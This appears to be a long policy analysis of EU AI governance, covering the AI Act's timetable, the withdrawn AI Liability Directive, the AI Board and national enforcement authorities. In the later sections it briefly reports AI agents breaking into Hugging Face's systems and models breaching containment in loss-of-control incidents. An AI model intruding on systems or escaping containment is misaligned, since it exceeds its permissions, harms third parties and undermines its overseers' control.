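### The original timetable

The law applied in four steps, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The table adds what each step needed to work.

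| Date | What would start to apply | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans; a duty for companies to train staff who work with AI | Commission guidelines on what the bans cover |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; AI Board and other EU bodies; national fines | Code of practice; Commission template for training summaries; national authorities and penalty laws |
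| 2 August 2026 | High-risk rules for listed uses; transparency duties; Commission fines for general-purpose models | Harmonised standards; guidelines with examples; working national authorities |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Harmonised standards; inspectors qualified to check AI as well as the product |

All four were calendar dates, and none moved automatically if an item in the right-hand column was late. The bans applied for six months before any authority could fine anyone for breaking them.

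The law gave older systems much longer to comply. A high-risk system already in use before August 2026 had to comply only if its maker later changed its design significantly, but public authorities had to bring theirs into line by August 2030. General-purpose models released before August 2025 had until August 2027. Even if every date had held, much of the AI in use in Europe would have stayed outside the high-risk rules for years. The omnibus later moved both high-risk dates, and the Commission now expects the main rules to be fully in place in August 2028.

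### Whether the postponement was necessary

The argument that it was necessary is strongest for general-purpose models. In December 2022 the governments had agreed only to decide later how to regulate these models, and a year later the EU's three largest economies opposed any statutory rules for them. Adding a code of practice let Parliament get binding duties into the law and gave the three governments reason to hope that industry would help shape the details. Those details would have been hard to write into the law anyway, because the technology had changed so much during the negotiation. The negotiators also had to finish before the European Parliament election in June 2024, or the file would have passed to new negotiators.

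That argument does not work for standards. The Commission's 2021 proposal already left the technical solutions to standards, other specifications or the maker's own engineering knowledge, before any bargaining with governments. The EU regulates machinery, toys and medical devices the same way, but regulators and makers can usually draw on long experience with those products. Nobody had comparable experience of testing a hiring program for fairness. Leaving authorities to the governments was not really a concession either, because each country organises its own administration and the Commission had never proposed otherwise.

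The argument against the postponement is that the Act fixed the dates but left the preparation to others. The high-risk rules needed work from the standards organisations, the Commission and 27 governments, and if any of them were late, companies would face a legal duty without knowing how to meet it. The guidelines on high-risk systems were due only six months before the rules were to apply, which is little time for a company that may have to redesign a product. In 2025 the European Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, after consultations had revealed what it called implementation challenges. The Commission was responsible for some of that support, so it had reason to blame the timetable, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU (2026) also cited implementation challenges when they amended the law.

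On balance, the negotiators probably could not have settled much more in 2023. But they could, without losing the deal, have made the rules for high-risk systems start only once the preparation was finished, because neither the November paper nor Parliament's demands depended on fixed dates. The main objection is that companies that will have to follow the standards help write them, and would have had less reason to finish if the rules could not start until they did. Adding a final deadline would have avoided most of that problem.

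## 2022 to 2026: the AI liability proposal that never became law

Under the AI Act, authorities can fine a company or order its system off the market, but people harmed by the system have to sue for compensation, mostly under national rules. On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make such lawsuits easier to win. It withdrew the proposal three years later, before Parliament or the Council had taken a position on it.

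### What the Commission proposed, and what it avoided

National fault rules usually require victims to prove that they suffered damage and that someone's negligent or intentional conduct caused it. In its proposal, the European Commission argued that AI could make this excessively difficult because outsiders often cannot tell why a system produced a particular output.

Parliament had already asked for stronger rules in October 2020, when it adopted a resolution by Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, calling for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. This would make them pay for harm even if they did nothing wrong. When the Commission consulted the public, consumer organisations, academics and citizens strongly supported strict liability combined with compulsory insurance. Most businesses thought it disproportionate, though smaller firms in particular were more open to easing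 the burden of proof.

The Commission sided mostly with the businesses. It left strict liability for a later review, partly because AI products that might justify it were not yet widely available. The directive would have kept each country's definition of fault and added two procedural tools.

The proposed directive would have helped victims get evidence. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to keep detailed records but gives victims no right to see them. Under the directive, a court could have ordered a maker or user to hand over the relevant records, even before a lawsuit began. The victim would have had to show that the claim was plausible and that the company had already refused a direct request. The court could have ordered only what was necessary and would have had to protect trade secrets. If a company disobeyed the order after the victim had sued it, the court would have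 presumed the breach of duty that the victim wanted the records to prove.

The other tool was a rebuttable presumption, an assumption that a court makes until the other side disproves it. If the victim proved a relevant fault, and the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, the court would presume that it had. The victim would still have to prove that the output caused the damage.

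### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's scoring system gives a self-employed translator a low score and automatically rejects her loan application. She borrows elsewhere at a higher rate and pays €2,000 more in interest. She suspects that the company that made the system trained it on too few self-employed people. The AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk and sets quality requirements for training data. She decides to sue the company.

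| What she must show | Ordinary fault rules | With the directive |
|---|---|---|
| The maker used inadequate training data | She proves it, often without the maker's records | A court can order the maker to disclose its records; if the maker disobeys during the lawsuit, the court presumes the breach |
| The inadequate data lowered her score | She proves it, probably with an expert | The court presumes it if it is reasonably likely; the maker can disprove it |
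| The low score led to the refusal | She proves it | She proves it |
| The refusal cost her €2,000 | She proves it | She proves it |

The directive would have helped her most in proving the link between the data and the score. Without it, even with the maker's records, she would need an expert to show that better data would have produced a higher score.

She would lose the presumption, though, if the maker could show that she had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. National law would still decide whether a court could compensate a purely financial loss. The directive also did not cover damage that followed from a human decision in which the AI had only given advice. If a loan officer had looked at the score and then refused her, the ordinary rules would have applied. The Commission reasoned that in such cases the damage can be traced to a person,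 so proof is no harder than usual. That reasoning is not very convincing when the loan officer always follows the system's recommendation.

### What the governments objected to

Work on the directive stopped while the AI Act was under negotiation, because the directive borrowed the Act's definitions and many of its duties. The Commission sent an updated version in July 2024. In the Council, the directive went to a working party on civil law rather than the telecommunications group that had handled the AI Act, so officials judged it mainly as a change to their countries' rules on lawsuits.

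According to France, most EU governments had expressed major reservations in May 2024 about continuing with the proposed AI liability directive. That autumn 14 governments sent written comments, which are in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). France asked the others not to resume negotiations, saying that French judges could already order a party to produce evidence and could presume a causal link. Czechia doubted that anyone could judge the need for the rules without experience of actual cases. Finland strongly opposed disclosure of evidence before a lawsuit, and Austria thought the benefit to victims would be minimal.

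Some governments that supported the directive's aim still objected to its text. The Netherlands supported a presumption but feared that the directive's conditions would make things harder for Dutch claimants. It gave the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair, either because the software failed to recognise the chair or because the steering was defective. To benefit from the presumption, the victim would have to prove that the software was the cause, which a victim cannot know. Belgium objected to the exclusion of human decisions, quoting a legal scholar's warning that companies could have people "rubberstamp" the output. Croatia was among the few that accepted the presumption as proposed.

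These objections were hard to satisfy together. Denmark wanted the directive to cover only high-risk systems, while Belgium asked why victims of other systems should get less protection. Italy wanted claimants to try to get evidence from the defendant before asking a court to order anyone else to disclose it, but Poland thought this could be excessively difficult for claimants.

Hungary, which held the presidency, tried to save the proposal by simplifying it. Its discussion paper, which the Council of the EU circulated on 25 October 2024, cut the article on the presumption from seven paragraphs to three, removing several of the conditions and the distinction between high-risk and other systems. This addressed the complaint about complexity but not the doubt about whether the directive was needed. *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported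 that at the next meeting, on 11 November, a large share of governments saw no added value in the directive, with France, Italy and Denmark especially vocal. Those three could not have blocked it alone, but with so many others doubtful, no presidency had much reason to bring it to a vote.

### Parliament's two committees

In Parliament, the Legal Affairs Committee led the work, with Voss as rapporteur. It asked Parliament's research service for a further impact study, which appeared in September 2024. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the study recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI and to software generally, and turning it into a regulation. The LexBlog summary lists discrimination and purely financial loss, such as the translator's, among the harms the study discussed. A regulation would have avoided 27 national versions of the rules. But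 governments that thought the narrow proposal unnecessary were unlikely to accept a much broader one, and Denmark cited the study in its comments as a reason for caution.

The Internal Market Committee, which had to give an opinion, was more sceptical. Its rapporteur, Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, rejected the text, arguing that Parliament should first see how the new product liability rules worked. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said existing law covered every known case. The Social Democrats and the radical left supported the directive. In January 2025 Voss defended it to the committee mainly as a way to simplify the rules for companies, which faced 27 different liability laws, but he said he would consider dropping it if it added no value. The news service Agence Europe covered the debate in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

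Hahn's argument and Czechia's have the same weakness. If victims cannot find out why a system harmed them, few will sue, so a lack of court cases may be a symptom of the problem. The Commission had said in its updated text, which the Council of the EU circulated, that high costs and long proceedings might deter victims from claiming at all. But it had no count of such victims, so neither side could show how large the gap was.

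The governments' own comments supported Voss on fragmentation. In France a court can order evidence before a lawsuit starts. In Lithuania a court can order disclosure only once the lawsuit has begun, although a claimant can ask earlier for evidence to be preserved. In Finland a victim who sues the wrong company pays that company's legal costs and cannot recover them from the right one. Czech law offers several ways to claim without proving fault, so a Czech victim may need less help. The translator's chances would depend a good deal on where she lived. The directive would have narrowed these differences without removing them, because it set only a minimum and left fault and damages to national law.

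### How the Commission ended the file

On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reported that critics called this a "strategic mistake", while people in industry hoped the withdrawal would simplify a patchwork of AI rules.

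The file had been open for more than 28 months, well above the average for laws completed at first reading, but much of that time was spent waiting for the AI Act. Voss planned to publish his draft in June 2025, with a vote of the full Parliament in February 2026, and Poland, which had just taken over the presidency, wanted to continue. The Commission was therefore predicting that negotiations would fail before they had started, though it was probably right, given the comments from governments.

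A week after the announcement, the political groups' coordinators on the Internal Market Committee decided to keep working on the directive (Kroet, 2025, *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules*). Voss and Brando Benifei, the Italian Social Democrat who had helped negotiate the AI Act, wrote to the Commission asking it to revive the directive as part of a later package on digital rules. But on 20 May the Internal Market Committee voted by 32 to 15 for an opinion that rejected the text and asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejection too (Agence Europe, *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*).

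The formal withdrawal appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025. Parliament could still have challenged it in court, but on 3 December the Legal Affairs Committee voted by an overwhelming majority not to. *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the centre-right firmly opposed a challenge, and that progressive members dropped the matter to avoid harming their case in another lawsuit.

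A challenge would have been difficult to win. In the 2015 case on emergency loans, the Commission won even though Parliament and the Council were close to a deal, whereas on the AI liability directive they were far from one. Parliament could have argued that the Commission had not properly considered its views, but one of Parliament's own committees had just called the directive unnecessary.

### What the new product liability law covers

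On the same day in 2022, the Commission had also proposed another liability law, a revision of the EU's 1985 rules on defective products. The Council adopted it on 10 October 2024 (Council of the EU, *Draft Minutes*, 2024), and it became Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It was easier to agree on because every member state already had product liability rules based on an EU directive, and the revision did not change national fault rules.

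The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Producers are liable for harm caused by a defect even if they were not at fault. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the producer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or link that the victim has shown to be likely. In the Dutch example, the parents could sue the maker of the vacuum cleaner without knowing whether the software or the steering had failed, because the maker is responsible for both.

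The law compensates people for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data files. It leaves out:

- purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy, unless they come with one of the harms above
- damage to companies
- the fault of a business that uses an AI system badly but did not make it

The translator would get nothing under this directive because she lost only money. Claims like hers again fall under national fault liability, as Baker McKenzie (2026) notes. She might also have a claim under data protection law if the bank or the maker had broken it, but the AI Liability Directive was meant for cases where such a breach, or its effect, is hard to prove.

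The rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*), so older systems stay under the 1985 rules. All 27 countries must write the directive into national law by the same date. If a country is late, victims there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company until it becomes national law.

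Some researchers think that the two liability proposals would not have been enough even together. A July 2025 study for Parliament found that neither dealt adequately with high-risk AI and recommended strict liability for it (Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*). Parliament had asked for something similar in 2020.

Courts may also fill part of the gap, as France had argued they could. DLA Piper's *Diritto intelligente* (2026) cites a Munich court's decision on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above search results, as a sign that courts are no longer waiting for the AI Act. The translator's problem is harder, because she would have to find out how the system had reached her score, while anyone can read an AI Overview and see what is wrong with it.

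### The attempt to bring it back in 2026

In summer 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such incidents made liability a political issue again, including the question of who pays when an AI system causes harm during testing, before any customer uses it.

When Parliament debated the global governance of AI on 22 October 2026, much of the argument was about the withdrawn directive. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, called the withdrawal a big mistake and asked the Commission to propose the law again. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she wanted a liability act that also covered testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right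 member who had led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the EU already had a full set of rules in the AI Act, parts of which did not yet apply.

Kokalari's reply does not address Benifei's point, made shortly before, that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). But it does raise a practical problem for the directive's supporters. The presumption against makers of high-risk systems depended on a breach of their duties under the AI Act, and the omnibus has postponed those duties to December 2027 or later. If the directive had passed as first proposed, it could have done little against those makers until then.

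Jozef Síkela told members on the Commission's behalf that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council", and the governments' comments from 2024 support this. But the Commission was also cutting back its digital rules by early 2025, and it gave up on this directive before Voss had written a draft. The Council's reluctance and the Commission's wish for fewer rules probably both contributed, and both remain. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin that October that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents (Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

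Reviving the old text would not have solved the new problem. Its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, and France had pointed out in 2024 that the text did not cover makers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Product Liability Directive does not help a company like Hugging Face, because it compensates only people and does not normally apply to a model still in testing, which is not yet on the market. A law for these cases would have to cover damage to businesses and harm before release. It might also need strict liability, which Italy had said in 2024 it would not accept even in a disguised form. As of mid-2026 the Commission had proposed no replacement, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Austria*.

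## Since 2024: the AI Board, where national officials meet the Commission

The AI Act came into force while the liability proposal was stalling, and 27 governments had to start applying it. The Act created the AI Board to help them apply it consistently. The Board also works on aligning national AI strategies, which the group of officials behind the 2018 plan had tried to do without a clear mandate.

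### Who sits on the Board

Each government appoints one representative for three years and can renew the appointment once. The current text of the law, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 65*, requires representatives to have enough authority in their own country to coordinate the national bodies that apply the Act and to collect information from them. Governments may choose anyone from a public body who has the right powers, according to a recital of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

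The Board began mainly as a meeting of policy officials. According to the European Commission's *Attendance List* (2024) for the first meeting, more than 20 of the 27 member states sent officials from a ministry or a central government office, usually the one for the economy or digital affairs. Denmark, Italy, Portugal and Romania sent agency officials, and Austria was represented by its chancellery and the University of Graz. Spain's AI Supervision Agency was the only specialised AI regulator to attend, and no national data protection authority did. Governments still had almost a year to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, so more regulators may have joined since.

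The European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, attends Board meetings as an observer without a vote. So do representatives of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which follow most single-market rules without being EU members, and, since September 2026, of Moldova. In March 2025 the staff of the two parliamentary committees that had handled the AI Act also asked to observe, but the Board postponed a decision, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025).

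### Votes, agendas and minutes

Each country has one vote on the Board, so Malta counts as much as Germany, unlike in the Council. Under the *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024), members try to agree by consensus. If one of them asks for a formal vote, a simple majority of 14 countries decides. The Board can also vote in writing in as little as five working days, and a government that does not reply counts as agreeing. Changing these rules takes two-thirds of the members, or 18.

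The AI Office attends without a vote but still has a good deal of influence. It calls the meetings and drafts the agenda and minutes, and under the 2024 rules it also chairs every sub-group. If at least three governments give reasons for adding an item to the agenda, the AI Office "should" add it under the rules but is not required to. It normally has to send documents only seven days before a meeting, so a ministry may have only a week to consult its own agencies about a technical text.

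The minutes rarely show which country asked for what. In March 2025 the members agreed that those who wanted their position recorded would have to say so when they spoke. The minutes of that meeting mostly attribute requests to "several AI Board members", which makes it hard for a national parliament, for example, to find out what its government asked for.

### Tasks and sub-groups

The Board advises the Commission and the governments so that they apply the Act consistently and effectively. *Article 66*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the original list of tasks, all of which the Board "may" carry out. For example, it can support joint activities by market surveillance authorities, but only if those authorities agree. It can also issue opinions and recommendations on any matter related to the Act, whether or not the Commission has asked for them, and it discusses the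 Commission's draft guidelines and implementing rules.

Sub-groups do much of the detailed work. The Act requires two permanent ones, one for market surveillance authorities and one for the authorities that approve outside inspectors. The Board has added others on subjects such as standards, general-purpose models, medical devices and regulatory sandboxes, which are schemes for testing AI under an authority's supervision.

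The two permanent sub-groups were among the last to start. In *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups* (2025), a letter to the governments' ambassadors, the European Commission asked for names by 15 September 2025. Countries that had not finished designating their authorities, a task due by 2 August, could send people from the bodies they expected to designate.

### What the ten meetings dealt with

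The rules require the Board to meet twice a year. It met twice in the last four months of 2024 and four times in each of the next two years.

The Board has discussed national implementation more often than any other topic. At its first meeting, on 10 September 2024, members compared national approaches (European Commission, *Artificial Intelligence Board kicks off work on uptake of AI*, 2024). At the second, in December, Malta, Finland and Slovenia presented theirs (European Commission, *Second meeting of the AI Board*, 2024).

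At the third meeting, in March 2025, members gave a fuller list of problems. They said they were short of resources and struggled to find technical experts. Several said that the Act could not work well without harmonised standards, and several asked how to apply the rules on approving inspectors. They also wanted a more coordinated approach to penalties. The Commission promised guidance on inspectors and penalties.

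Many of these problems lasted. In October 2025 members were still discussing the difficulties of applying the Act in their own countries, according to ERTICO, a transport technology network. In June 2026, ten months after the legal deadline for setting up market surveillance authorities, they reviewed progress on that task (*EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*, from the news service Digital Watch). They discussed the appointment of authorities again in November 2026. The Board could expose the delays to other governments but had no power to end them.

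The Commission could involve governments late when it prepared guidelines. The Board discussed the guidelines on banned practices and on the definition of AI in December 2024, and the Commission published them in February 2025. In March, several members asked for more consultation of governments and more time to comment. The Commission scheduled a briefing on the content of these guidelines for 28 April, more than two months after publishing them.

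**Codes of practice** gave the Board a more formal role. Independent experts chosen by the Commission wrote the code for general-purpose models. The AI Office and the Board had to make sure that it covered at least the duties in the Act, according to Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). The experts missed the deadline of 2 May 2025. The Commission and the Board declared the code adequate on 1 August, one day before the duties began to apply.

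**National AI strategies** came before the Board through the revised voluntary plan. In June 2025 the Board's innovation sub-group heard a presentation of the OECD's review of that plan and gave feedback on it. At the Board's seventh meeting, in March 2026, the Commission set out its next steps for aligning the strategies (European Commission, *Seventh AI Board meeting*, 2026). The Board is better placed to do this work than the earlier group was, because it has a legal basis, a secretariat and regular meetings, but governments can still ignore the result.

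**Incidents** became a regular subject for the Board in 2026, though its role was only to listen and discuss. The AI Office's safety team had been briefing the Board on technical developments since at least March 2025. At the ninth meeting, on 17 September 2026, the Commission described what the most capable models could now do and reviewed several recent AI incidents (The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026)). Members also discussed temporarily lending staff from market surveillance authorities to the European Data Protection Supervisor. The tenth meeting, on 18 November, returned to incidents and also covered the automation of AI research (the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026)).

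### From draft to final text: the code on AI-generated content

The code on labelling AI-generated content shows what the governments can do when they are involved early. Companies must disclose realistic fakes and mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The voluntary code describes practical ways to do both.

The Board created a sub-group on transparency when the Commission launched the work in September 2025. In another letter to the ambassadors, *Member States’ nominations AI Board sub-group on transparency* (2025), the European Commission asked each country for one technical-level representative. This may have been a response to the complaints that spring about too little consultation.

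A first draft appeared in December 2025. The second draft took into account comments that governments sent through the Board, as well as comments from members of Parliament and hundreds of companies, academics and civil society groups. The experts leading the drafting presented it to the Board in March 2026 and answered questions. The Board reviewed the final version in June. According to the Commission's page on the Board, the Commission and the Board confirmed on 9 July that the code was adequate. The duties applied from 2 August.

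In its account of the second draft, the Commission credits governments with contributions but does not link any particular change to them, so the account does not show whether they altered anything important or only corrected details. Governments probably had the most leverage at the end, because if the Board had refused to call the code adequate, companies could not have been confident that following it was enough. But a refusal in July would have left companies less than four weeks to find another way to comply, and governments had little reason to want that. The Board's position was weaker because both codes were finished late. By the time its members had to give a formal view, delay had become worse for everyone than a flawed text.

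### An elected chair from 2027

Under the 2024 rules, the country holding the Council presidency also chaired the Board, so the chair changed every six months. Hungary, Poland and Denmark chaired it first. The Board had until 1 January 2026 to decide on a lasting system, and in March 2025 it created a sub-group to review the rules. Late in 2025, MLex's *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* reported that plans for an election had stalled. Cyprus and then Ireland chaired the 2026 meetings.

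The members endorsed new rules on 18 November 2026, under which they will elect the chair for a two-year term. The first meeting under these rules is expected in early March 2027.

The main gain from an elected chair should be continuity. No country has chaired more than two meetings in a row, which is barely enough to start a project and report on it. At the current pace, an elected chair would lead about eight meetings. The first elected chair would probably still be in office when the postponed high-risk rules begin to apply.

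Electing the chair also separates two jobs that can conflict, chairing the Board and negotiating for the Council. In March 2026, Cyprus did both. It chaired the Board, which was helping governments apply the AI Act, while negotiating for the Council on the omnibus, which would postpone parts of the Act. It also briefed the Board on those negotiations. An elected chair can concentrate on how the law works in practice, but the Board may hear less directly about what ministers are planning.

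Rotation would eventually have given every small country a turn as chair, which elections do not guarantee. A two-year term may also suit ministries with more staff. But every country has one vote, so the large ones cannot choose the chair by themselves.

The new rules cannot change the AI Office's role as secretariat or its job of preparing the agenda, because the Act assigns it both. The AI Office's right to chair the sub-groups comes only from the 2024 rules, so the members were free to withdraw it. The Commission's summary of the changes mentions only the new way of choosing the chair.

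### The Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum

The Scientific Panel is one of two other bodies that began work in June 2026. Its members are independent experts whom the Commission appointed in their personal capacity, and its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The panel helps the AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose models and can alert it to systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The companies had to say in which cases their models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since.

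The Advisory Forum represents companies, civil society groups and others affected by the Act, and advises both the Commission and the Board. The Commission established it on 1 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission established AI Act Advisory Forum*). In November its members elected Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, as co-chair for commercial interests, and Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, as co-chair for non-commercial interests. They also discussed AI companions and AI agents as subjects on which the AI Office might want advice (European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*).

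Both bodies started late, so the rules for general-purpose models had applied for ten months before the Commission had either the panel's scientific advice or the forum's views on how to enforce them.

### How much power the Board has

No government has to follow a Board opinion. If the Board recommended that all countries treat a certain hiring program as high-risk, a national authority could still decide that it was exempt.

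The EU gave more power to an earlier, similar body, the European Data Protection Board. It brings together the national authorities that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.

| | AI Board | European Data Protection Board |
|---|---|---|
| Members | One representative per government, mostly from ministries | The head of one data protection authority per country, and the European Data Protection Supervisor |
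| Chair | Rotated every six months; elected for two years from 2027 | Elected for five years |
| Secretariat | The AI Office, part of the Commission | Staff of the European Data Protection Supervisor, who answer to the board's chair |
| Dispute between national authorities | The Board can advise; the Commission decides | The board decides, normally by two-thirds, and the authorities must comply |

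The privacy law puts one national authority in charge of each company that operates across borders, usually the one in the country where the company has its main EU office. That authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and it does not accept their objections, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute.

The European Data Protection Board's rulings have greatly increased some companies' fines. In 2021 the Irish authority planned to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Other authorities objected, the board ruled on the dispute, and the final fine was €225 million. In 2023 the Irish authority had not planned to fine Meta for sending European Facebook users' data to the United States, but the board required a fine, which came to €1.2 billion.

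The AI Act has no lead authority. Each country can act against an AI system on its own market. If one country restricts a system and another objects within three months, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. If it was, the other countries must also act against the system. If not, the first country must lift its restriction. The AI Act therefore provides for binding settlement of disputes too, but by the Commission. The procedure normally starts only after a country has restricted a system, so it doesn't address an authority's failure to act.

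### Should the Board be stronger, or should there be one regulator?

Supporters of a stronger Board can cite its minutes from March 2025, when several members stressed that countries needed to interpret and apply the Act uniformly. Otherwise, a company selling the same hiring program in 27 countries could face 27 interpretations of the exemption for systems that pose little risk. The Board's advice reduces this problem only if national authorities want to agree. If those authorities settled disputes together instead of leaving them all to the Commission, they would also act as a check on it. The Commission writes the guidelines, provides the Board's secretariat and has its own political interest in how strictly countries apply the law.

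The Board in its present form is poorly suited to making binding decisions, however. The privacy board can make them partly because EU law requires its members to be independent of their governments. The AI Board's members mostly work for ministries, some of which also promote the AI industry. Few people would trust an economy minister's representative to vote on an order against one of that country's largest companies. Binding powers are also less necessary for AI. Ireland is the lead privacy authority for so many technology companies that other authorities needed a way to overrule it, whereas the AI Act lets every national authority act on its own territory and has the AI Office supervise the makers of general-purpose models.

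A single EU regulator for all AI systems would go further. The best argument for one is expertise, which the Board's members said was hard to find. Twenty-seven countries are competing with one another and with AI companies for the few people who can test a complex system, and a single regulator could hire them on behalf of all the countries. Campaigners have called for more central capacity, at least for the most capable models. An open letter to the European Council, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), argued that the EU should be able to check developers' claims about computing power and test results instead of relying on their declarations.

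The case for central EU enforcement is weaker for high-risk systems. Programs that score job applicants or decide who receives a benefit work in national languages and under national employment or welfare law, which EU inspectors would have to learn for each country. National authorities that already inspect medical devices or machinery would lose part of their job to a body that did not know the products. Governments fought during the negotiations to keep control of live face recognition, so they would also be reluctant to let an EU body inspect AI that their police use. A separate EU agency would also face court rulings, dating back to 1958, that limit how much discretion the EU can delegate to bodies outside its main institutions. The AI Office avoids that problem because it is part of the Commission.

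A narrower change would probably bring most of the benefit. The market surveillance authorities, which the Act requires to be independent, already meet in one of the Board's two permanent sub-groups. They could settle disputes about individual systems by binding vote, while the ministry officials in the full Board continued to advise. Few disputes are likely before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, so there is time to make the change. But the Board cannot give itself this power through its rules of procedure, so the Commission would have to propose an amendment to the Act that gave up one of its own powers.

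## 2025 and 2026: rules in force before the means to apply them

By early December 2026 the AI Act's bans had applied for 22 months, and companies that broke them had been liable to national fines for 16 months. In most countries the risk of a fine was theoretical, because governments had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would investigate and fine companies, and most missed the deadline. The AI Board discussed the delay repeatedly but could not end it.

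### What would count as an effect

If the law works, companies should change or withdraw some products. People should complain, and authorities should investigate and sometimes impose fines. Eventually fewer people should be harmed, for example because a hiring program stops rejecting qualified applicants over 50.

Some of these effects are much easier to observe than others. Fines are usually public, but a law that every company obeyed would produce none. A company may switch off a feature for its European customers without announcing it. Harm is the hardest to measure because nobody counted how many people AI systems had treated unfairly before the Act.

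Enforcement figures are therefore the most practical measure, and the Act should produce them, because market surveillance authorities must report to the Commission every year and tell it and the other countries about any measure they take. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains these duties but gives no number of complaints, investigations or fines, and neither does *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for Parliament. Both texts mainly describe how the system works, so there may have been cases they don't mention, but the Commission would have had good reason to publicise a first case.

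### Which countries had named their authorities

Each government had to appoint at least one market surveillance authority and one authority to approve outside inspectors. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) tracked their progress from February to July 2025 through official websites, press articles and legal blogs, using machine translation where necessary. On 23 July, 13 governments had not announced any authority, and 21 had not sent their parliaments a bill giving an authority legal powers. Only Denmark and Lithuania finished in time. This method misses unpublished decisions, so the true position may have been slightly better.

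Two later counts come from the Commission's list of national contact points and from a table kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks.

| Date | Countries | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (the deadline) | 2 of 27 | Authorities with legal powers | Pinto |
| March 2026 | 8 of 27 | Contact points on the Commission's list | Marcelin |
| June 2026 | 9 of 27 | Both kinds of authority appointed | Future of Life Institute |

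The Commission's list is a poor guide. It includes eight countries but marks the national decision as not yet final for three of them, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. It also leaves out Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which the institute counts as finished.

Germany became the tenth country on 29 July 2026, when its implementing law took effect and gave the central role to the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and energy (Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026)). Poland's lower house had passed a similar law in June. Austria still had no authority at the end of July, according to the opposition Green party (Grüne, 2026), which blamed a year of quarrels over who should be responsible. A party press release is not a neutral source, but the institute's June table also lists Austria as having appointed nobody.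 At least ten of the 27 countries had therefore done what the law required by late 2026, and the true number is probably somewhat higher, since other governments may have finished in the autumn.

Some published figures look far better. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), which maps the 27 member states and three neighbouring countries, lists 72 bodies and describes only about two countries as lacking a defined structure. It counts Austria and Belgium among the countries with one central regulator, although neither had formally appointed one by June. It probably includes bodies that governments had chosen but not yet given powers. The law firm CMS goes further in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, writing that all governments complied. Its figure includes existing inspectors of products such as lifts, toys and batteries, who will check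 AI built into those products. One is the Greek recycling agency. These inspectors exist, but few could test hiring software.

None of these counts covers the authorities' staffing or funding. The only official figure is still the Commission's 2021 estimate of 1 to 25 full-time staff per country.

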